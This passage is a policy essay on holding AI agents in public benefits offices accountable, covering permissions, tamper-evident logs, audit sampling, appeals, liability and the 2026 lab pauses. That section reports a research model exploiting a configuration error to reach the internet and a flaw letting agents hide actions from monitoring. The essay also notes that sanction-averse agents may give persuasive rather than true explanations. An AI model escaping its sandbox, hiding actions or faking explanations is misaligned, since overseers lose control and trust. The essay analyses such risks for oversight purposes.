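### An identity and a narrow permission

When the agent asks the payments system to suspend Marta's benefit, the system must check where the request came from. A common method uses a pair of keys, which are very long numbers. The agent signs each request with a secret key, and the payments system checks the signature with a matching public key. A certificate links the public key to the benefits office. The signature keeps out impostors and stops the office from denying that it made the request. The method fails if someone steals the secret key, or if several agents share one and nobody can tell which of them acted.

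Estonia's planned identities for agents would do something similar for the whole country. The Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026) describes "AI ID codes" that would let an owner restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or acting within a financial limit, so people would no longer have to give an assistant access to everything they can do themselves. Prime Minister Kristen Michal said it must be clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible. So far Estonia has only decided to develop the codes, and according to DigiconAsia, enforcement, liability and the timetable are unresolved. The codes would make it easier for Marta to prove whose agent suspended her payment, but they wouldn't settle whether its owner owes her anything.

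A permission limits what an identified agent can do. The agent in this example may suspend a benefit for up to 14 days, at most 50 times a day, and its permission expires each midnight. After 14 days, Marta's payments resume unless an official extends the suspension. The payments system has to enforce these limits, because the agent could also make mistakes in enforcing them itself. If the payments system also checks a list of withdrawn permissions before every request, an official can cut the agent off at once. Otherwise, an agent that loses its authority at nine in the morning could continue until midnight.

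In an opinion article for the Mail & Guardian, the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky calls such a set of limits an "authority budget". He argues that an assistant for retrieving documents should never be able to suspend a grant just because it can reach the database. That is sensible, but narrow permissions can combine in unexpected ways. An agent that isn't allowed to suspend anything might mark Marta's identity as unverified, and the payments system might then automatically stop paying her. The office therefore has to test what each permission can trigger in other systems.

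### What a log can prove

The agent should record what it did, when, and on what evidence. The office can make later changes to these records visible by storing a hash with each one. Each hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the record and the previous hash.

In a toy version, each record is a number. The program adds it to the previous fingerprint, multiplies the result by 7 and keeps the last two digits as the new fingerprint.

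| Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone changes the first record to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 84 | 91 |
| 30 | 98 | 47 |
| 45 | 01 | 44 |

Changing the first record changes every fingerprint after it, unless the false record has the same fingerprint as the original. If there were only 100 possible fingerprints, a forger could soon find such a record. SHA-256, a widely used method, has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share one.

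If the office controls the whole log, though, it can change a record and recalculate everything that follows. So somebody outside the office, such as a court or an ombudsman, needs to receive the latest fingerprint regularly. If the office sends it every night, the only records it can secretly rewrite are that day's. A related design combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one is left. With 10,000 suspensions a year, Marta could use 14 other fingerprints to check that her record was among them, without seeing anyone else's case.

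None of this shows that a record was true. The log would preserve the agent's false conclusion that Marta had a job in March. It also won't contain actions that the agent never recorded. To find unrecorded suspensions, an auditor can check whether every suspension in the payments system's own log has a matching entry in the agent's log.

An office should also keep its logs for as long as it can reopen a case. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. But under Robodebt, people had to answer questions about wages from more than five years earlier.

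### Reasons that a claimant can use

In its letter to Marta, the office could say only that it has found undeclared income. It would help her much more by explaining that a café's €1,400 payment in March led it to believe she worked that month, and that it would not have suspended her benefit if she had earned the money before her claim. She would then know that she needs her January payslip.

The Court of Justice of the European Union came close to requiring this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step wouldn't be enough.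 A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

That right, under the EU's data protection law, covers automated decisions, so an office might try to avoid it by having an official approve each suspension. Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap because it applies to decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, even if a person makes the decision. Someone who suffers a significant harm to her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Like the rest of the Act, Article 86 generally doesn't cover simple rule-following software.

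Explanations can also be false, because an agent built on a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision. An auditor can test the reason by removing the March payment from a copy of Marta's file and rerunning the agent several times, since its answers may vary. If it still suspends her benefit, the reason in the letter was wrong.

### One appeal, many cases

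Marta needs to reach an official who can restore her money and has time to read a payslip. Tsipursky adds that people without a smartphone or a reliable connection should be able to ask for a review in person. Otherwise they might have to challenge a mistake through the same website that made it. The office should decide within the 14 days, and ideally payments would continue during the appeal, as the royal commission recommended for disputed Robodebt debts.

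Cranefield and Oren describe four remedies from research on public services. For Marta, they would mean that the office pays her the missing €900, covers her late-rent fee, penalises whoever was responsible, and changes the rule so the mistake doesn't recur.

The last remedy matters most to other claimants. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake about 100 people in a year and only 20 appeal. If all 20 win and the office does nothing else, the other 80 remain without money they were entitled to. An office with a good log can find and reopen every suspension based on a single late wage. Robodebt's tribunals could not make the department do this.

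### Why an auditor draws 299 cases

An audit can find mistakes that nobody appeals against. Suppose the fault with late wages affects 1 percent of suspensions. The chance that a randomly drawn case is free of the fault is 0.99, so the chance that *n* cases are all free of it is 0.99ⁿ. An auditor who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once needs to get that figure down to 5 percent:

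0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

She therefore has to draw 299 cases. At half an hour each, this takes about 150 hours. If the fault affected 5 percent of cases, she would need to draw only 59, and if it affected 0.1 percent, she would need 2,995.

These numbers hold only if she recognises the fault whenever she sees it. If she recognises it 60 percent of the time, she needs 498 cases. If she finds no faults in 299 cases, she can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent, but among 10,000 suspensions that could still mean almost 100 people.

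An auditor can find faults that affect a small group more easily by sampling that group directly. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 suspensions concern people with irregular incomes, and half of those are wrong. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of these errors, she would have to draw about 600 cases from the whole list, but only five from the group itself. She must choose the cases herself from the payments system's list, because an office that supplies the list can leave out the embarrassing ones.

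Public bodies may find regular audits difficult because they are used to occasional approvals. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials and found that established oversight generally existed only where the law required it. Compliance staff could veto a project, and some project teams had scaled back their plans before showing them to these staff. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI. Six interviews in one country are too few to establish how common this is.

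Auditing the company that built the agent's model is a separate job from auditing the institution that uses it. California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how far they used outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire an independent auditor. Some outside scrutiny is voluntary. According to Tsipursky, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators might discover that a model deceives its users or helps with cyberattacks, but they would have no reason to look at how a benefits office treats late wages, so the model could pass every test even if the office used it badly.

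### Stopping the agent and renewing its authority

Officials can decide in advance when to stop the agent, as stock exchanges do with trading halts. Suppose they recheck 100 random suspensions each week and stop the agent if more than five are wrong. If 10 percent of all suspensions were wrong, the rule would stop the agent in more than nine weeks out of ten, but at 1 percent it would almost never do so. The rule is good at catching a sudden failure but would miss a small, steady fault, so the auditor has to look for those.

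Tsipursky wants officials to show that they can cut off an agent without its cooperation. In this example they would withdraw its permission in the payments system. The office must also decide what happens to claimants once the agent is cut off. If payments continue by default, the main cost of a false alarm is some money paid to people who weren't entitled to it.

Renewal is for systems that nobody has a particular reason to stop. The agent's mandate could expire after two years unless parliament reviews the audit results and the record of appeals and votes to extend it. Supporters of the agent would then have to make their case again. The vote means little if the office can't manage without the agent, so parliament could require a yearly trial in which caseworkers run the service without it for a week. The trial would also show whether the office could cope if the agent were stopped between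 votes.

### Who can impose consequences

Most of these safeguards produce information, which an office can ignore if it faces no consequences. In ancient Athens, officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. Those who lost could be tried and sentenced to exile or death. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who includes the right to impose a sanction among the defining features of accountability. The sanction can be taking back delegated power.

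Software can't be punished in the ordinary sense. The Executive Brief's *Estonia plans digital IDs for AI agents to prove who acted* reports an argument by two Georgia Tech professors, Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, that the fines and criminal penalties the law uses to discipline human agents don't work on software. Sanctions therefore have to fall on the office, its managers or its suppliers.

Courts have rarely accepted the defence that the machine was to blame. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Marta's position is harder because her loss is unpaid income. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software but mainly compensate for injury, damaged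 property and lost data. She would have to rely on data protection law or on national rules about when the state pays for its mistakes, which vary by country.

A law could make the office liable for every wrongful suspension and let it recover the money from a supplier at fault. If 100 mistakes a year cost the office €2,000 each, preventing them would be worth up to €200,000 a year to it. But a public office pays with taxpayers' money, so the people who designed the rule may not bear the loss. Some consequences have to affect them more directly, such as losing their post or permission to use the agent.

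Claimants' own agents will make mistakes too. The Executive Brief contrasts two companies' policies. Target treats a purchase made by a customer's authorised agent as authorised by the customer, while American Express has promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. If Marta's assistant reports the wrong income, an office that followed Target's approach would treat the mistake as hers, while one that followed American Express's would correct the figure without penalising her. The second approach seems fairer to someone who can't afford a better assistant.

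### Argentina's automated companies

A bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress in May 2026 raises the problem of consequences more sharply. Under Article 14 of the draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), any type of company could operate through algorithms or AI agents without employees, as long as it put "Automatizada" in its name. The legal person would be the company, not the AI system, although press reports called the bill a plan for "non-human corporations". The company would pay from its own assets for any damage its systems caused. The draft limits most owners' liability to what they agreed to invest, though a court could hold the owners or controllers liable if someone used the company to break the law or defeat other people's rights.

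Suppose such a company, with assets of €10,000, checks claims for a benefits office and wrongly costs 100 people €2,000 each. They can recover at most €100 each from the company. An ordinary limited company can also go bankrupt, but it has managers who may fear prosecution or a ruined reputation. Compulsory insurance would help claimants get their money, as would a rule that the benefits office remains liable when it uses a contractor.

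The bill's second new form, an organisation run largely by code on a blockchain, would depend more on people. According to legal analyses reported in The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), it would need a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations when it is set up. President Javier Milei argues that a legal category would make such entities easier to regulate, because regulators would know whom to approach. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replies that removing a clearly accountable person creates the kind of gap company law is supposed to prevent. Milei is right that a registered company is easier to sue than anonymous software, but Harari's objection still applies once the company has spent its money.

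The government has since partly backed down. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling bloc in the Senate, announced in August that every automated company would need a responsible person. But she said this could be a "legal person" with enough expertise to control automated systems, and a legal person can be another company. Unless the final wording requires a human in the chain of responsibility, one company with few assets could answer for another. The bill still isn't law. Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026) lists what the Senate passed in a sitting in late November, and the companies bill isn't on the list.

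### Agents that demand accounts from one another

Cranefield and Oren propose that agents should take part in accountability themselves, both by explaining their actions and by demanding explanations. They borrow a description of the process in three phases, which could work in Marta's case like this:

1. **Information.** The benefits agent asks for a suspension and gives the March payment as its evidence.
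2. **Debate.** The payments agent asks which month's work the café was paying for. The benefits agent doesn't know.
3. **Judgment.** The payments agent refuses the request and sends the file to an official.

This would check all 50 suspensions a day before anyone lost money, which would take more resources than any auditor has. The agents could also learn from it. For example, the payments agent might tell the benefits agent to always ask for the payslip. An agent that expects such questions has to decide in advance what evidence to keep.

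Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it may face a sanction. This holds only if its designers have made it avoid sanctions, and an agent that avoids them too strongly may learn to give persuasive explanations instead of true ones. The two agents could also share a blind spot, especially if they use the same model. For example, both might assume that people always receive wages in the month they earn them. Cranefield and Oren present their proposal as a research agenda and haven't tested it in a public service. An office could reasonably use it as an extra filter, with people auditing the agents' exchanges as well as their decisions.

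### Which powers the safeguards give people

Together the nine safeguards support all four powers of effective control, but Marta can use only a few of them herself. She can ask for reasons and appeal, and she can check her own record if the office lets her. She influences the purpose only as one voter among millions, and she can't stop the agent herself. To have it stopped, she depends on an auditor, a court or a parliament with the authority and some reason to overrule the office.

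| Safeguard | Power it supports | Who can use it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public mandate | Set the purpose | Parliament | Vague terms, and groups too small to influence a vote |
| Identity | See what it does | The payments system, courts and claimants | Whether the responsible body will pay |
| Narrow permission | Stop it | The body that grants it | Harm through other connected systems |
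| Record | See what it does | Auditors, and claimants for their own case | False or missing entries |
| Reasons | See what it does, contest its decisions | Claimants | Explanations that don't match the real cause |
| Appeal | Contest its decisions | Claimants with time and help | People who never appeal |
| Audit | See what it does | An independent auditor | Rare faults, and findings that nobody has to act on |
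| Suspension of the agent | Stop it | The office or a regulator | Who does the work afterwards |
| Renewal | Set the purpose, replace it | Parliament | Votes with no workable alternative |

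## When is using automation safer than restricting it?

Even with all nine safeguards, the agent that suspended Marta's benefit will sometimes be wrong, so a government could reasonably decide not to let software suspend benefits at all. But under a ban, claimants may wait longer for their money, and overworked staff may start using AI without telling anyone.

One inequality can roughly compare the two policies. It is a simplification devised for this comparison, not a result from the literature. Using automation is safer than restricting it when

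B + sH > (1 − c)E + qL

The left side is the harm that comes with a restriction, and the right side is the harm that comes with use.

- **B** is the harm the system prevents, such as evictions after late payments.
- **s** is the share of automation that a restriction drives out of sight, and **H** is the harm if all of it went there. A caseworker who pastes claimants' files into a chatbot on her own phone adds to this term.
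- **E** is the harm from the system's errors, and **c** is the share of it that somebody corrects in time.
- **q** is the chance of lock-in, and **L** is what lock-in would cost.

### Two invented offices

Suppose two benefits offices buy the same software. For both, B is 40, s is 0.3, H is 50, E is 60 and L is 1,000, in millions of euros over ten years. The first office keeps its caseworkers and settles appeals within days. The second dismisses most of its caseworkers and takes a year to settle them.

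| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Share corrected in time (c) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Chance of lock-in (q) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Harm with a restriction | 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 55 | 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 55 |
| Harm with use | 0.3 × 60 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 28 | 0.8 × 60 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 98 |
| Safer policy | Use | Restriction |

The same software can be safe in one office and unsafe in another, because either of the second office's weaknesses alone would reverse the result. If the first office let its appeals slow down but kept its caseworkers, the harm from use would rise to 58. If it dismissed its caseworkers but kept its appeals as fast as before, and q rose to 0.05, the harm would be 68.

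The sum leaves out who bears the harm. If most of E falls on claimants with irregular incomes, the office should work out the inequality for them separately. The sum also treats the choice as all or nothing, although requiring a person only for refusals may keep most of B and avoid much of E.

### Which terms people dispute

People who want to build automated institutions think B is large because present offices leave many needs unmet. They also think that s is close to 1 (the "it comes anyway" claim) and that good design can raise c.

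Supporters of restriction think c is low, as it was under Robodebt. They may also think that more caseworkers could prevent much of the harm in B. Part of their argument doesn't fit into the sum, because a parent's right to have a judge listen isn't a quantity of harm.

People who fear gradual disempowerment mostly dispute q and L. They would accept that a single office looks safe but object to adding up offices one at a time. People who care most about ownership object that the calculation takes the system's purpose as given. A system that prevents 40 units of harm under one minister may cause as much under the next, so they think estimates of B mean little until it is clear who can give the system orders.

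### When the sum misleads

If L has no upper limit, the calculation stops being useful. Suppose the loss from lock-in is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000. A chance of 1 in 10,000 then adds 100 to the right side, which outweighs everything else in the example. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 for something that has never happened, so the answer depends on a guess. An opponent can make the same argument on the left side by claiming that a restriction carries a tiny chance of an equally terrible loss, for instance because a hostile country builds the system first. It makes more sense to ask whether the office can keep the loss within limits, and to refuse the system if it can't.

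Small chances also add up across many institutions. If 100 institutions each have a 1 percent chance of lock-in and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one gets locked in is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. A country can probably tolerate one locked-in institution, and the chance of five or more is only about 0.3 percent. But if all 100 depend on the same supplier, they may all get locked in together, and the chance of that could be as high as 1 percent.

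The expected number of locked-in institutions is one in both cases, so calculating the risk for each institution separately can't show the difference. A country that can't reverse automation in any of its 100 institutions is probably much more than 100 times worse off than a country that can't reverse it in one, because it has no working institution left to help rebuild the others. Someone has to assess the risk across all the institutions, and a ministry buying its own software has no reason to do that.

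### What happens to offices that don't automate

An office that keeps its caseworkers may still have to handle requests made by claimants' AI. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define "agentic flooding" as a surge in requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. They searched 13 areas of government in 12 countries and started with 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, demand had changed in a way consistent with that, and officials or a reputable source had publicly attributed the change to AI. That left 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions.

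In 87 percent of the cases, people used AI to write text with little effort and mostly handled the rest of the procedure themselves. Some German social courts largely blame AI for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

Schmitz and colleagues say their data can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. They probably also missed cases, because an official can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not in a form with a few boxes. They consider the strain moderate so far.

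The backlog could grow quickly in an office with no spare capacity. If caseworkers can handle 8,000 claims a month and agents raise the number filed to 12,000, the backlog grows by 4,000 a month. After six months it is 24,000, and a new claimant waits three months.

The quickest remedy is to make applying harder. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most flooding, judging by earlier surges. But fees and compulsory appointments deter poorer people and those who struggle with computers more than others. A €20 fee matters little to a company that files claims for a share of each €3,000 payout, but a lot to someone with no income. Charging people to apply for welfare is also illegal in many places. Other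 barriers, such as puzzles meant to distinguish people from programs, fail as agents improve.

Governments responded in 56 percent of the 84 cases. In 21 they introduced AI tools, nearly always for a single step such as sorting public comments. They made access harder in 14 and made small changes to the service itself in 13. Schmitz and colleagues would prefer governments to prepare by identifying the most exposed services and linking them to digital identities. An office could then limit each person to one open claim without charging a fee.

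Flooding therefore raises B, because an office without software may fall further behind than it does today. This is a good reason to prepare early but a weaker reason to let software decide claims, since identity checks and clearer forms would remove some of the strain.

### Do bans hold?

Italy's ban on ChatGPT gives a rare measurement of s at work. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose significantly.

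The recovery doesn't prove that the programmers had evaded the ban, since some may have gone back to working as they had before. Kreitmeir and Raschky's follow-up with over 36,000 programmers also had more mixed results, with less experienced programmers briefly producing more and better code during the ban. The rise in evasion is the more relevant result, and it took only days. But the ban also led OpenAI to add privacy notices and an age check, and Italians got the service back after about four weeks. A short ban with clear conditions can change what a company does even if many users evade it.

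Rules for public bodies are easier to enforce, but agencies can still get around them. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers there and in Austin, which has a similar ban, had repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run photographs for them. An officer who has to ask another force for each search will probably make far fewer searches, so s is above zero but well below 1. A benefits office could similarly evade a ban by buying risk scores from a contractor, which is a good reason for the restriction to cover the decision itself, whoever owns the software.

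### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", as it told Bloomberg in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

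Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, and says no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to safety projects. Anthropic's chief executive writes that it needs to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

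| Measure | What it stopped | What went on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Training of its most capable models | Tests of its defences | Ended on 1 October, with internet access blocked |
| OpenAI's cancelled release | GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on a successor | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | Other research, and sales of current models | Runs until January at the earliest |
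| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to make later ones more capable, for 14 days | Safety and security research with the model | In force as an experiment |

UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. So the companies did use the time, but it's harder to tell whether they used it well. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

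Outsiders also can't check that Anthropic's delay happened as described. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. It accepts that Anthropic did move something, because the company's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic still released new versions of two models on 9 November.

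A pause can also be fully observed and barely delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how much delay different measures would cause. Six weeks without pretraining gained a median of two or three days because other research continued, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A 14-day wait after every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. But it makes sense that a wait after every model would gain more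 time than a single pause in pretraining, because it slows the whole process.

These pauses are decent evidence that a leading company can survive stopping some of its work for several weeks. We can infer little from them about longer restrictions, because OpenAI's pause lasted less than a month and both companies could end their measures whenever they chose.

### Calls for common limits

Many people in the industry want restrictions that bind everyone, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They didn't ask for a slowdown, and they wrote that the tools for one don't exist yet.

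OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one such tool in November. Developers would agree not to cross a common limit until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki expects important new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that companies' figures aren't comparable. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 80. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their errors per token are 0.80 and 0.64, and the second appears to have crossed the limit. Dividing by the number of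 characters instead would fix this. Pachocki also mentioned "other measurements", so the objection doesn't refute the proposal.

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Amodei also proposed that the US government be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Hours later, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These remain proposals, although according to the article, the midterm election results have made legislation more likely.

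Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In terms of the inequality, he thinks sH is enormous at a global scale. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or say whether he would want a pause that included every country. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that America is serious, and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing to China.

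They disagree mainly about whether China would join a pause. No pause so far has tested that, because one company stopping for six weeks gives another government little to respond to.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a middle course between speeding up technology in general and slowing it down. People would put more effort into technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His examples include better ventilation against epidemics, software that can be proved free of certain faults, and tools that help people judge what they read. He prefers defences that many people can run for themselves, because a government that controls a defence alone can use it against its citizens.

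For a benefits office, this would mean starting with tools that detect forged certificates, help claimants appeal, or search past decisions for errors. Suppose such tools raised c in the second office from 0.2 to 0.6, and the caseworkers the office kept to run them lowered q from 0.05 to 0.02. The harm from using automation would fall from 98 to 44, below the 55 from restricting it.

One difficulty is that people can often use the same tool to attack and to defend. While OpenAI's agents were testing its defences, the company found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression program that much web software uses. OpenAI reported the flaw, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions. An attacker who found the flaw first could have run code on other people's computers. Whether such a tool helps defenders more than attackers depends on who gets it first and how fast everyone installs the correction.

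It also matters whom a defence protects. The Dutch childcare model defended the treasury at the expense of innocent parents.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) raises a deeper problem, the possibility of a technology so destructive and so easy to use that no ordinary defence would be enough. If advanced AI is like that, building defences faster doesn't remove the need for restrictions. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), to which Buterin was partly responding, takes the opposite side and argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. That is a claim that B is huge, and it hardly addresses the right side of the inequality.

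Buterin moved partway towards the first group's position in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He accepted that defences may come too late if AI far more capable than people is only a few years away. In that case he would first make people legally liable for harm. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, using chips like those Aguirre proposes, whose permission to run international bodies would renew every week. So d/acc is a way to reduce how often restrictions are necessary, but it doesn't rule them out.

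### Conditions and tests

Rearranging the inequality shows how many errors an office has to correct in time before use becomes safer:

c > 1 − (B + sH − qL) ÷ E

With the figures for the two offices, c must be above 25 percent if the chance of lock-in is 1 percent, and above 58 percent if it is 3 percent. If the chance is 5.5 percent or more, no value of c is high enough, even with an excellent appeals process, because the expected harm from lock-in alone is at least as large as the harm from a restriction.

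Each of the terms gives a condition, and the dispute over ownership adds one more.

| Use is safer if | Term | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Going without the system does serious harm that cheaper remedies can't prevent | B | Offices with equally well-funded caseworkers, or with simpler rules, still leave more people unpaid |
| A ban would drive much of the automation out of sight | sH | Ban the tool in half the offices, chosen by lot, and compare how much hidden use each half reports anonymously |
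| The office corrects most errors before they do damage | c | Plant known errors in test files and count how many the office corrects before a payment would be due |
| The office can go back | q | Caseworkers run the service for a week without the system, at short notice |
| The worst loss has a limit | L | Count the public services that would stop if one supplier shut down |
| People outside the office can stop the system | All | A court, auditor or parliament has stopped it, or a similar one, against the minister's wishes |

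The test for hidden use is the least reliable, since staff who break a rule may not admit it even anonymously. The week without the system is a more convincing test, but an office could pass it by postponing difficult cases, so the testers should count unfinished files as well as payments. An office that passes once may also fail in five years, when the remaining caseworkers have retired.

The first three conditions can compensate for one another. For example, an office can accept a somewhat lower c if the system prevents a great deal of harm. The last three should be minimum requirements wherever a mistake could be large, because failing one of them removes the means of repairing failures in all the others. An office that fails one of these three could still let software pay claims while people decide refusals, much as the Emirates' government says it keeps agents out of its riskiest services.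 The office could try again once it has hired enough caseworkers to meet the requirement.
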